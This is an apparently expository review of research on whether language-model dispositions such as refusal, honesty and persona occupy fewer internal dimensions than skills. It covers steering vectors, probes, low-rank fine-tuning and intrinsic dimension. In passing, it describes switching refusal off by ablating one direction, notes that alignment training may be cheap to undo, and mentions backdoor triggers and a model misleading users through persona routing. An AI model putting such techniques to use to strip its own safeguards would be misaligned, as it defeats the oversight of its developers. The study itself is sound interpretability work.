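# Are behavioral dispositions in language models lower-dimensional than their capabilities?

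## What the question means: dispositions, capabilities and five senses of dimension

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its developers first train it on an enormous body of text, which is called pretraining. They then fine-tune it by training it further on far less data, so that it answers questions, declines some requests and keeps to a certain manner. Researchers study two kinds of property in the resulting model. A capability is something the model can do, such as solve a quadratic equation or name the capital of Mongolia. A disposition is how the model tends to behave when it could behave otherwise, such as whether it refuses or complies, or whether it flatters or contradicts the user.

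Several lines of research suggest that dispositions have a simpler internal structure than capabilities. In the best-known result, researchers could switch refusal on and off in a range of open models through a single direction in each model's internal state. A single direction is unlikely to hold everything a model knows about organic chemistry. This contrast motivates the hypothesis that traits such as honesty, bias or persona (the character a model acts as) depend on a few dimensions, while skills and knowledge depend on many. If that is right, alignment training, which mostly aims at dispositions, may take little effort, and undoing it may take just as little. The hypothesis is hard to assess as it stands, largely because researchers use "dimension" for at least five different quantities.

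### Telling a disposition from a capability

Gilbert Ryle, who made "disposition" a technical term in philosophy in 1949, applied it to both capacities and tendencies. Place (1998), in *Dispositions*, distinguishes the two by measuring a capacity by its upper limit and a tendency by what is typical. A weightlifter who has lifted 200 kilograms once has the capacity to do it, but someone who has told one lie in forty years does not have a tendency to lie. Below, "disposition" means only a tendency.

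In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. A model that refuses to write malware isn't trying to write it, so on their account the refusal is no evidence that it can't. They use a behavioral test for trying. A model counts as trying to add if its output changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording does. For example, a model asked for 23 + 34 may print 57 because it added the numbers, or because it was instructed earlier to print 57 whatever the question. Changing 23 to 24 distinguishes the two cases, because the answer should change only if the model is adding.

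In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) distinguish capabilities from propensities by what makes the behavior more or less likely. They follow Ryle in calling both "dispositions" and use "propensity" for a tendency. Capabilities vary with the demands of the task, which for arithmetic might be the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying. Propensities vary with incentives, so to test honesty under pressure one would change how the user justifies the request, how urgent it sounds and whether anyone appears to be watching. The shape of the relationship may also differ, since success at arithmetic falls as problems get harder, while a model can be either too honest or too dishonest for a task.

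All of this concerns behavior. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) make this explicit by defining a trait as a score computed from a model's inputs and outputs. They call the trait consistent to the extent that the score stays the same across samples. Such definitions don't imply that a trait has few or many dimensions inside the model, so the number has to be found by experiment.

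Instruction following is harder to classify as a disposition or a capability than refusal or algebra is. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) gave Qwen3.5 models of different sizes ordinary questions with a perverse instruction, such as to choose a wrong option or to return twice the correct number. They counted how often each model gave the correct answer anyway, using only questions it had got right under the normal instruction. On a school reading test, the smallest model (0.8 billion parameters) gave the correct answer 95.72% of the time and the largest (27 billion) 4.15%.

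This could be a disposition to answer correctly or an inability to follow the instruction. The small model had the right answer, and naming a different letter seems easy. But compliance mostly grew with model size, as skills do, and the experiment can't show that the small model could have complied. On one arithmetic dataset, however, the largest model solved more problems than the 9-billion-parameter model but ignored the doubling instruction more often, which looks more like a disposition.

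*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner case of the same kind. When the developer's standing instructions conflicted with the user's, Llama-3.1-8B followed the developer in only a tenth of trials, although its internal state contained a readable signal about how to resolve the conflict. The failure seems to lie in how the model uses that information.

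### Activations, weights and ways to change them

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation *h*, for each token. Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model, has 26 layers and activations of 2,304 numbers. A direction is a unit vector *v* in that 2,304-dimensional space, and the dot product *v·h* gives the amount of *h* that lies along it. The linear combinations of a set of directions form a subspace, whose dimension is the number of linearly independent directions in the set.

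The weights, the numbers that training adjusts, sit in matrices that multiply the activations, with nonlinear steps in between. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it uses. A rank-one matrix is a column vector times a row vector. Its output is always a multiple of the column vector, and the multiple depends only on how much of the input lies along the row vector. In practice, matrices often have full rank even though a few directions account for nearly all of their effect. Stable rank reflects this concentration by dividing the sum of the squared singular values by the largest squared singular value. The singular values are the strengths with which the matrix acts along its independent directions. If they are 10, 1, 1 and 1, the rank is 4 and the stable rank is 1.03.

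Fine-tuning comes in two main kinds. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the model trains on example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL) it writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Either kind can adjust every weight or use a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each chosen matrix *W* and learns an addition to it:

W' = W + BA

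Here *B* is tall and narrow and *A* is short and wide, so their product has rank at most *r*, a small number. A square matrix of Gemma's width has about 5.3 million entries, while a rank-one addition to it has only 4,608 parameters.

Researchers can also leave the weights alone and change the activations while the model runs. Steering adds a vector:

h' = h + av

where the number *a* sets the strength. Directional ablation removes whatever lies along *v*, so that h' = h − (v·h)v. A common way to find *v* is to average the activations for texts with some property, average them for texts without it, and take the difference of the two means. A linear probe changes nothing. It computes *w·h* for some learned direction *w* and compares the result with a threshold, to detect whether a property is present.

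### Five things to count

| Sense of dimension | What one counts | How one finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Trainable parameters | The fewest adjustable numbers that reach a set share of full fine-tuning's performance (the intrinsic dimension) | Train with fewer and fewer |
| Rank of the weight change | Independent directions in W' − W | Cap the rank with LoRA, or fine-tune fully and inspect the change |
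| Steering directions | The smallest subspace of activations that reliably induces and suppresses a behavior | Add and ablate |
| Detection directions | The fewest directions from which a probe can read a property | Train probes |
| Factors between models | The underlying scores that account for how models differ | Factor analysis over many models |

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) gives a strict definition of dimension for steering. A behavior has steering dimensionality *t* if control improves as one uses more directions, up to *t*, and then levels off. This must hold both when one adds the directions to induce the behavior and when one ablates them to suppress it, and the model must still write coherent text. Both tests matter because a vector can be enough to induce a behavior that the model ordinarily produces by another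 route, and only ablation tests whether it does.

A small number in one row of the table is usually not evidence for a small number in another. Parameter count and rank, for example, can differ widely. Suppose *M* is a fixed random matrix of full rank, and training adjusts only the number *c* in W' = W + cM. The change then has one trainable parameter but full rank. The rank-one LoRA addition above has thousands of trainable parameters but only one direction.

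Rank and steering are more closely connected, but the implication holds only one way. Replacing *W* by W − v(vᵀW) is a rank-one change that has the same effect on that matrix's output as ablating *v* from it. So if ablating one direction everywhere suppresses a behavior, a rank-one edit to every matrix that writes to the activations will suppress it too. The converse does not hold, because a rank-one LoRA addition pushes the activations by an amount that depends on the input, usually at many layers, and the nonlinear steps in between can spread its effects over many directions in later layers.

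The best direction for detecting a property can differ from the best direction for steering it, because a probe also uses coordinates that help it cancel unrelated variation. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first holds the property plus some unrelated variation, and the second holds only that same variation. The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first and recovers the property exactly. But the means of the two classes differ only on the first coordinate, so steering along the probe's direction puts half of the push's squared length on a coordinate unrelated to the property.

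*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested this on truthfulness and sentiment in three models. It used a continuous family of directions proportional to (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the difference of means and Σ describes how activations vary within each class. A small λ gives roughly the best probe, and a large λ gives the plain difference of means. The comparison held the disturbance to unrelated text constant. Steering favored directions nearer the difference of means in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

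The gap can be much wider. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B about invented places and people. A probe separated invented entities from real ones perfectly, but when the researchers added the difference of means to the activations, the model refused less and made up more. For a simpler behavior, whether the model wraps its output in code formatting, one direction both detected the choice and reversed it.

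They also built two directions that each detected invented entities almost perfectly and found them nearly perpendicular (a cosine of 0.11, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). So a successful one-direction probe shows that one direction is enough to read a property, but not that the property lies only along that direction. The size of the angle also doesn't predict whether steering will work. Galeone and colleagues found that behaviors they could steer had cosines as near to chance as behaviors they couldn't.

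Some of the reported gaps between detection and steering directions may arise partly because the two were derived from different kinds of text. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) found average cosines of only 0.025 to 0.037 between directions that detect human values in text and directions that steer a model toward them. But its probes separated text that involves a value from text that doesn't, and a passage attacking tradition still involves tradition. Its steering vectors came from text that emphasizes the value.

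Unlike the other senses, factors between models describe a population. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) reduces the differences among many models working as agents to six behavioral factors, including how talkative, responsible and energetic they are. Such a result depends on which models are in the sample. If every model refused equally often, refusal would contribute no factor, however many directions it took up inside each of them. Two traits with separate mechanisms would also merge into one factor if developers always trained them together. Voudouris and colleagues similarly criticize statistical ability scores because one system's score changes when researchers add or drop others, which a property of the system itself shouldn't do.

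### A worked example: the parity of ten bits

Suppose a network receives ten bits, each 0 or 1, and must classify the number of ones as even or odd. Its early layers compute the answer and store it in a single coordinate of a later activation, as +1 for even and −1 for odd. The rest of the network uses only that coordinate.

At that point parity looks one-dimensional. A probe along the coordinate reads the answer without error. Adding a large positive value to the coordinate makes the network answer "even" to any input, adding a large negative value makes it answer "odd", and ablating the coordinate leaves it with no answer. Training can reverse every answer by setting a single parameter, a multiplier on the coordinate, to −1.

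The computation behind the coordinate is another matter. Write each bit as *z* = +1 for a zero and −1 for a one. The answer is then the product of all ten:

p = z₁z₂ ⋯ z₁₀

Flipping any single bit in any of the 1,024 possible inputs flips the answer, so someone who knows only nine of the bits knows nothing about the answer. Even and odd inputs also have the same average, because each bit is 1 in half of the inputs in each group. The difference of means, which works perfectly on the answer coordinate, is therefore zero on the inputs.

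A language model could likewise combine dozens of features of a request, such as the topic, the stated purpose, whether the setting is fictional and what the user asked before, and represent the result along one direction. Steering along that direction would control whether the model refuses, but would not change the rule that determines which requests to refuse. Similarly, turning parity into a majority vote in the parity network would require changing the computation. Steering along the answer coordinate could not do this, because that coordinate no longer carries the number of ones.

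The expression of a behavior and the computation that decides when it occurs can therefore have very different dimensions, and most steering experiments measure the expression. The parity example also undermines the argument that dispositions are lower-dimensional because a single direction can express one, while learning a skill takes many parameters. That argument compares the output of a disposition with the internal computation of a skill. Computing parity is a capability by any definition, and its output also has a single steering direction.

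Real models show the same split. Calibration, the match between how sure a model says it is and how often it is right, has two parts. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found one direction in Qwen2.5-7B that tracks how often the model will get a question right (a correlation of 0.80) and another, almost perpendicular to it, that tracks the confidence the model states. Steering along the confidence direction moved Mistral-7B's average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 65% down to 23% or up to 99%. This controls a disposition, but it raises or lowers stated confidence on every answer alike, so it does not improve calibration. To do that, Miao and Ungar had to read the model's internal estimate for each question and steer its stated confidence to match.

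Reasoning at length is mixed in a similar way. Some models are trained to work through problems in long chains of steps, checking and backtracking as they go. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce this in the corresponding base models using only 5 to 15 steering vectors, one for each type of reasoning step. Steering closed about 76% of the gap in mathematics scores between the base and reasoning models when the reasoning model was trained by RL, and 11% when it had learned by SFT from another model's reasoning.

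The 76% is striking, but the reasoning model ran alongside the base model throughout, and the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add and when. The 5 to 15 vectors are ways of expressing a reasoning step, and the experiment didn't measure how many dimensions are needed to time those steps. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) found that a vector computed from a base model's activations made the reasoning model backtrack but not the base model, so a network can contain a direction that its later layers don't use.

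### A weak and a strong hypothesis

The weak form of the hypothesis is that shifting a disposition takes fewer trainable parameters, or a lower-rank weight change, than a comparable gain in capability. The strong form is that dispositions lie along a few directions in activation space, so that adding to the activations within some small subspace reliably induces the behavior, and removing that subspace reliably suppresses it.

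The weak form can be true even if the strong form is false. Pretraining may have built complex mechanisms for both a polite character and a rude one, spread over hundreds of directions, and fine-tuning may only need to shift the balance between them. The superficial alignment hypothesis is a similar view, since it holds that fine-tuning mostly selects among ways of responding that the model already has. The strong form implies only part of the weak form. If a behavior such as refusal is mediated by one direction, rank-one edits can suppress it, but making the model refuse a different set of requests could still be difficult.

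The weak form depends on which dispositions and capabilities count as "comparable". *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out of a model, from absent ones, which the model has to acquire by training. Bringing out a latent skill might take no more than changing a disposition. An experiment that compares refusal with facts the model has never seen could therefore favor the weak form merely because the model could already refuse and did not have the facts. A fairer test compares a latent trait with a latent skill, or a new trait with a new skill. If the trait took as much to produce as the skill, that would count against the weak form.

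## Theoretical reasons to expect a difference, and reasons to doubt it

### Why traits come in bundles

Most pretraining text comes from people, and people's traits are correlated. Someone who writes malicious code, for example, is more likely than most to be malicious in other ways. A model that has learned such correlations can use one clue about a writer to predict much of what that person will write next. *Thousand-Dimensional Structure* (Africa and Irving, 2026), a research proposal from Resolution, treats these correlations as the likely source of low-dimensional structure in models. A model trained on next-token prediction learns whichever traits occur together in the text, whether or not they ought to.

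Coupling between traits doesn't by itself make the number of dimensions small. Suppose writers vary on 100 traits, and every pair of traits has a correlation of 0.3. One axis then accounts for about 31% of the variation between writers, and the other 99 account for 0.7% each. Two writers at the same point on the main axis could still differ along the other 99, even though pushing a model along the main axis would shift all 100 traits at once and look like a one-dimensional disposition.

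### Choosing a character and building a skill

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give a fuller account of how fine-tuning might exploit these bundles. In pretraining, they propose, a model learns to simulate a great many characters, because predicting a speech or a forum argument requires some model of the person behind it. Post-training, the fine-tuning that produces a chat assistant, then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. Each training example, with input *x* and answer *y*, acts as evidence about who the Assistant is:

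P(persona | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, persona) · P(persona)

Training a model on an answer raises the probability of characters who would have given that answer. Because traits are correlated across characters, training on one behavior also changes others. The result is still a distribution over characters, so the prompt can narrow it further.

This suggests why dispositions might take little training data to change. Picking one of a million equally likely characters takes log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits of information. If every training answer is twice as likely to come from the right character as from any other, each answer supplies one bit, and 27 of them raise that character's probability from one in a million to over 99%. New knowledge, by contrast, has to be supplied in full. For example, teaching a model random three-digit telephone extensions for 1,000 employees takes about 10,000 bits by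 any method.

The 20 bits are enough only because the model already learned the characters in pretraining. A character with a prior probability of one in a trillion would take 40 bits, and one that the model never learned can't be selected. Gradient descent also only approximates Bayesian updating.

More importantly, the number of bits needed to select a character doesn't determine how many dimensions characters vary along. Twenty bits could specify a single number to 20 binary places or set 20 independent switches. A distribution over a million characters has 999,999 free parameters, so selection could in principle move a model in that many ways. The selection argument therefore supports only the weak hypothesis, that dispositions take little training to shift. The strong hypothesis also requires the characters to lie along a few axes, which could happen only if their traits are coupled.

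Some evidence suggests that post-training reuses what pretraining built. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took trait directions from early pretraining checkpoints and found that they still steered the same traits in the finished model. But Marks and colleagues point to studies that found features specific to post-trained models. These were under 1% of the features in one study, and they often concerned refusal. This is a problem for the argument, because refusal is the best-known disposition with a single direction, and post-training may have built part of it from scratch.

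A commenter on *The Persona Selection Model* objected that the theory explains results only after the fact. Its main example is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code starts to misbehave much more broadly. The commenter argued that the theory would have fitted equally well if this hadn't happened, since one could have said that most insecure code comes from careless programmers, not malicious ones. A co-author replied that the relevant comparison is with the same model before fine-tuning, and that code with unprompted vulnerabilities is evidence of malice even if most bad programmers mean well. The reply is convincing about the direction of the change, but it doesn't help determine the number of dimensions, because the theory doesn't specify in advance how many bundles of traits there are or which traits belong to each.

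### Between one dimension and a trillion

Africa and Irving hope to find a structure of roughly 1,000 dimensions that describes how different aspects of behavior are coupled. They reject the simpler picture in which models vary along a single axis from good to evil and aligning one only requires setting its position on that axis. At the other extreme, a large model has around a trillion weights, and nobody understands alignment well enough to specify a trillion numbers.

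This is a research target proposed in July 2026, not a measurement. A thousand dimensions is also low only compared with the number of weights. It is a billionth of a trillion weights, but over 40% of the 2,304 dimensions in Gemma 2-2B's activations. If the proposal is right, individual traits could still have simple directions, but describing a persona as a whole would take more than a few.

Part of the reason to expect a difference comes from deep linear networks, which leave out the nonlinear steps and whose training researchers can solve exactly. These networks learn the strongest patterns in their data first. If what a group of traits has in common is a stronger pattern than the differences among them, training should shift the traits together before it separates them. The changes from a short fine-tuning run might then look lower-dimensional than those from a long run on the same data.

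Africa and Irving don't expect the structure to stay fixed, because the space a model learns in pretraining reflects human-level behavior and so can't be the space of behaviors open to a superintelligent model. They also worry that fixing behavior along 1,000 dimensions could push the bad behavior into other dimensions.

### When a rank-one update acts like a steering vector

A different line of theory asks when fine-tuning has the same effect as steering. *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* answers this for linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism by which a language model moves information between tokens. In this mechanism, query and key matrices (W_Q and W_K) determine how much token *i* takes from token *j*, while value and output matrices (W_V and W_O) determine what it writes into its own activation. With xⱼ as the activation at token *j*, what token *i* receives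 is:

oᵢ = W_O W_V Σⱼ (W_Q xᵢ · W_K xⱼ) xⱼ

Now add a rank-one matrix baᵀ to one of the four. If it goes into W_O, the extra output is always a multiple of *b*. If it goes into W_V, the extra output is always a multiple of W_O b. The text can change the size of the push and its sign but never the line along which it acts, whatever data the model trained on. If the addition goes into W_Q, the extra output is instead

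(a·xᵢ) W_O W_V Σⱼ (b·W_K xⱼ) xⱼ

which is a weighted mixture of the tokens in the context, so its direction depends on what they are. An addition to W_K has a similar effect. For example, a query update that makes the model attend more to dates will push the activation toward whatever dates the document contains.

The experiments in *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* agreed with the theorem. Value and output updates produced shifts of exactly rank one. Query and key updates produced less concentrated shifts and needed larger weight changes for a comparable effect on behavior. When all four matrices could change, the two pathways interacted, so their effects weren't additive.

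The theorem applies to both traits and skills. A rank-one value update trained on algebra problems also moves that layer's output along a single line. To derive a difference from the theorem, one would have to show that dispositions mostly change the information attention passes on, while skills mostly change which tokens the model attends to.

Another possible dividing line is between behaviors that apply everywhere and behaviors that depend on a condition, but the evidence is mixed. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) compared steering vectors with LoRA on tasks that require a model to use information it learned only indirectly in fine-tuning. The vectors matched or outperformed LoRA when the new behavior was unconditional. On backdoor tasks, where the behavior should appear only after a trigger, the vectors reached high validation accuracy, so a constant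 vector could produce the triggered behavior. They scored below the original model only on the final test, which measured whether the model could use the information indirectly.

A fixed vector can support conditional behavior because the later layers are nonlinear, so the same push can have different effects on different inputs. But converting an adapter into a fixed vector can still lose this conditional behavior. *First-Order Steering* (2026) describes one method, which replaces the adapter's input-dependent pushes with their average over a dataset, since the average is the constant vector with the smallest mean squared distance from them. If an adapter pushes toward refusal on half of the inputs and equally hard toward compliance on the other half, the average is zero.

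### Low rank in a model's outputs

*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) looks for low-dimensional structure using only a model's logits, the scores for each possible next token that the model converts into probabilities. The logits are arranged in a matrix with one row for each opening passage and one column for each pairing of a continuation with a candidate next token. Each entry is the model's logit for that token after that passage and continuation, minus its average logit over all tokens. If the matrix has low rank, the model's logits after one opening passage are a weighted sum of its logits after others.

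Golowich and colleagues generated continuations of Wikipedia passages by combining a model's outputs on unrelated text, and even on scrambled nonsense. The combined predictions matched the model's own predictions more closely than an earlier training checkpoint's did.

The singular values of the matrix fell off roughly as i^(−α), with α = 0.536 for the model OLMo-7B. The squares of the singular values have a finite sum only when α is above 1/2, and in that case a fixed rank achieves any given accuracy however large the matrix grows, whereas below 1/2 the necessary rank grows with the matrix. An untrained OLMo-1B had α = 0.374, so this low-rank structure comes from training.

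However, "low" here mostly means that the rank stops growing, and a fixed rank can still be enormous. If the power law with α = 0.536 continued forever, the first 500 dimensions would hold only about 39% of the total squared size, and reaching 90% would take about 40 trillion dimensions. At α = 0.6, it would take about 57,000.

The result also gives no reason to expect dispositions to be lower-dimensional than capabilities, since the matrix covers everything the model writes, including algebra and chemistry. A skill can have very low rank and still be hard to learn. Golowich and colleagues prove that a model has logit rank *d* exactly when it can be rewritten as a machine whose state is *d* numbers, with each new token multiplying the state by a matrix. Such a machine can track the parity of a string of bits with one number, which starts at +1 and changes sign whenever a 1 arrives. Yet parity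 with random errors in some of the answers is a standard example of a problem that is hard to learn from samples.

### What a disposition has to know

A disposition is a policy that covers many situations, but the selection argument treats a character as an item on a list. Honesty illustrates the difficulty. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarizes a distinction that Christiano and colleagues drew in 2021 between two ways a model could answer questions. A "direct translator" gives the answer that the model internally represents as true, and a "human simulator" gives the answer that a person would reach from the evidence available to them. A direct translator needs a mapping from its internal representations to answers for every subject its knowledge covers, and that mapping could be as complex as the knowledge itself.

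Switching between the two policies might still take only one dimension if the model has already learned both, but the difficulty is getting training to make the switch. The two policies give the same answer wherever the person's evidence is accurate, so examples of that kind provide no information for choosing between them, however many there are. The twenty bits are easy to learn only if the training data also includes examples where the policies give different answers.

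Even for simpler traits, the situation affects how a character behaves. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) placed models with assigned personas in different fictional games and found that only some personas stayed recognizable. The stable ones had more "anchors", features of behavior that deviated from the norm in the same direction in every story. A sociable persona in a Llama model had six, partly because its liking for conversation translated directly into the action "talk". Across 30 pairs of model and persona, the number of anchors explained 65% of the variation in consistency. A persona with few anchors is harder to describe as a constant shift in the model's behavior, because its effect changes with the setting.

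*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) found that ordinary steering poorly imitates how a prompt changes a model's activations, partly because a prompt's effect varies from token to token. Steering along one direction with a strength that varies by token worked better, and compared well with prompting for steering personas. It still fell short on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, because the more complex instructions needed more than one direction.

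Values may be even harder to describe in a few dimensions. A tendency to cooperate could be nearly one-dimensional in a game where every player's goal is known. Among real people, a cooperative agent has to work out what they want, which is about as complicated as the people are. If pretraining has taught a model what people value, post-training may only need to get the model to act on that knowledge. But this won't necessarily settle what to do in situations that no character in the pretraining text ever faced.

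### Behavior outside any persona

Low-dimensional control over personas is of limited use if something else in the model also determines its behavior. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on whether anything does. On the "operating system" view, the network is a neutral simulator and all goal-directed behavior belongs to the characters. On the "shoggoth" view, the network has its own goals and merely plays the Assistant. On the intermediate "router" view, post-training builds a simple mechanism that selects which character to present.

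Their example of a router involves two characters. Alice knows about events up to 2025, and Bob's knowledge stops in 2020. Suppose a developer trains the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to make Alice lie or to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. In the second case, the system misleads the user even though neither character is dishonest, so removing a "lying" direction from the activations might change nothing.

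Some evidence suggests that the Assistant's preferences affect more than its own replies. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was flipping a coin to decide between asking a question about dice (heads) and asking for help poisoning a city's water (tails). When continuing the user's message, the model gave a probability of 88% to "heads" and 1% to "tails". Over many variants of the message, the corresponding base model was typically near 50–50. This rules out the idea that post-trained models are still neutral predictors, but it is consistent with all three views. On the operating system view, for instance, the Assistant's traits have spread to everything the network writes.

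### Selecting a skill is cheap too

The most direct objection is that the argument about selection applies to capabilities as well as character. If pretraining leaves a model with a million procedures, choosing one of them takes about 20 bits, the same as choosing one of a million characters.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) used RL to train steering vectors that improve reasoning. The vector at the last layer mostly made the model more likely to open with a word such as "To" or "Step". Starting the answer with such a word, without the vector, gained 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's benefit, even though the word can't have taught the model any mathematics.

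Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured how many bits of information it takes to adapt a model to a task. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score with access to the model's weights. The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or an adapter. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so their figures are upper bounds. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the pretrained Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on school mathematics problems. No pretrained model in the study had scored above 29.6% without adaptation. For translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on a standard quality score.

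At the highest scores, the results of Vergara-Browne and colleagues are evidence against the hypothesis. Their best scores with the pretrained Olmo3-7B were similar for mathematics (67.6%) and instruction following on IFEval (68.5%), but reaching them took about 5 million bits for mathematics and 25 million for instruction following. This fivefold difference isn't decisive, because instruction following is only partly a disposition and a shorter program may exist for either task. Still, if dispositions generally took fewer bits than capabilities, one would expect instruction following to need fewer bits than mathematics.

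Researchers have not settled whether post-training mostly selects skills or also builds them. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes and another in which small models seemed to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a way to tell the two apart. The method encodes each training example using the model as it stood before training on that example, adds up the bits, and subtracts the number of bits needed to encode the same data with the final model. The difference is the predictive information that the model absorbed from the data. An ideal Bayesian learner choosing among a million equally likely options would absorb at most about 20 bits, however long the dataset and whether the options are characters or skills.

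## How many trainable parameters a change of behavior or skill needs

One way to compare traits with skills is to count how many parameters training must adjust to change each. Researchers have done this for skills since before chat assistants existed, and the counts are often surprisingly small.

### Training in a random subspace

The standard method comes from Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*. They froze a network's *D* weights at their starting values θ₀ and let training adjust only a short vector *v* of *d* numbers:

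θ = θ₀ + Pv

Here *P* is a fixed random matrix with *D* rows and *d* columns, so each number in *v* shifts every weight in the network, in random proportions. Researchers train the network with a small *d*, then repeat with larger values. The intrinsic dimension of the task is the smallest *d* at which the network performs well enough.

A toy example from Li and colleagues shows why *d* can be much smaller than *D*. It has 1,000 parameters, of which the first hundred must sum to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. These ten conditions leave 990 directions in which the parameters can change without violating any of them. A random ten-dimensional subspace almost surely contains a solution, and a random nine-dimensional one almost surely doesn't, so the intrinsic dimension is ten, the number of conditions the parameters must meet.

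Real tasks rarely have exact solutions, so Li and colleagues had to choose a performance threshold. They first required performance indistinguishable from that of full training, but the dimension then varied widely and sometimes came close to *D*. They settled on 90% of the fully trained network's performance. By that standard, a network of 199,210 weights needed about 750 dimensions to classify handwritten digits. Across 20 networks whose sizes varied by a factor of 24, the dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33.

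Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta applied the method to language models in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), using the pretrained weights as θ₀. RoBERTa-Large, which has hundreds of millions of weights, needed 207 trainable parameters to reach the 90% mark at judging whether two sentences are paraphrases, and 774 at judging whether two questions are equivalent. The smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608 and 8,030. They also pretrained a model from scratch and measured the dimensions of six tasks as it trained. Each task's dimension fell over the course of pretraining, even though pretraining never used the tasks' data. Harder tasks kept higher dimensions than easier ones.

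Recognizing a paraphrase is a skill, so by 2020 there was evidence that training a few hundred parameters can teach a model some skills.

### What the number measures

*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) turns this procedure into a definition. The intrinsic dimension of a set of solutions is the smallest *d* for which a random *d*-dimensional plane meets the set with probability one. If the solutions form a flat set, the intrinsic dimension equals the number of conditions, as in the toy example. But if they form a bounded set, however large, it equals the total number of weights, because a random plane with fewer dimensions has some chance of missing the set. The paper also suggests looser definitions that accept approximate solutions or require only a high probability of meeting the set. The 90% threshold is a tolerance of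 this kind, and the measured dimension depends on it.

The number of trainable parameters needed also depends on where training starts. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (Cheng, Eslamian et al., 2026) derives a formula for this number when the loss around a solution is shaped like a bowl, steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. The number depends on the steepness and on the distance and direction from the starting weights to the solution. Two tasks with identically shaped bowls and equally distant solutions can therefore need different numbers of trainable parameters, if one solution lies in a steep direction from the starting weights and the other in a nearly flat one.

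Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model, so a small intrinsic dimension can mean either that a behavior is simple or that the model was nearly able to produce it already. The number alone doesn't distinguish these cases, and most of the disagreement about the results below comes from this ambiguity.

### Learning to reason with thirteen parameters

The most extreme result concerns mathematics. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, wanted adapters far smaller than LoRA allows, since even a rank-one LoRA trains about 3 million numbers in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix *W* as follows:

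W' = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

*U*, *Σ* and *V* come from the singular value decomposition of *W*, which splits a matrix into independent directions and their strengths. TinyLoRA keeps only the strongest few directions, and the main experiments used two. Each *P* is a fixed random 2 × 2 matrix, and training adjusts only the coefficients *v*, so the update can only recombine the two strongest directions of each matrix. Many matrices can share the same coefficients, so the whole network can have as few as one trainable parameter.

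Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an assistant model, on GSM8K, about 7,500 grade-school word problems. They used RL, sampling four answers to each problem and rewarding those that matched the correct result. Training 13 parameters, which fit in 26 bytes, raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. SFT with the same numbers of parameters reached only 83% and 84%.

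The baseline for these figures is doubtful. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model scores 76% in the text but 88.2% in the main results table, where 76.0% is the score of the 3-billion-parameter model. The table's baselines come from an earlier study, so a different prompt or test procedure might explain the gap, or one of the figures may be a mistake. If the baseline is 88.2%, training thirteen parameters adds less than four points. The 90% rule would then give GSM8K an intrinsic dimension of zero for this model, because full fine-tuning reaches 91.7% in the same table and the untrained model already exceeds 90% of that, which is 82.5%.

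The harder benchmarks are better evidence, because the model had more room to improve. These are the scores of the same model in percent, averaged over six benchmarks (GSM8K among them) and on two mathematics competitions:

| Trained parameters | Average of six | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3 | 3.3 | 30.0 |
| 13 | 50.1 | 16.0 | 54.5 |
| 196 | 53.2 | 16.7 | 57.5 |
| 392 | 54.4 | 16.7 | 65.0 |
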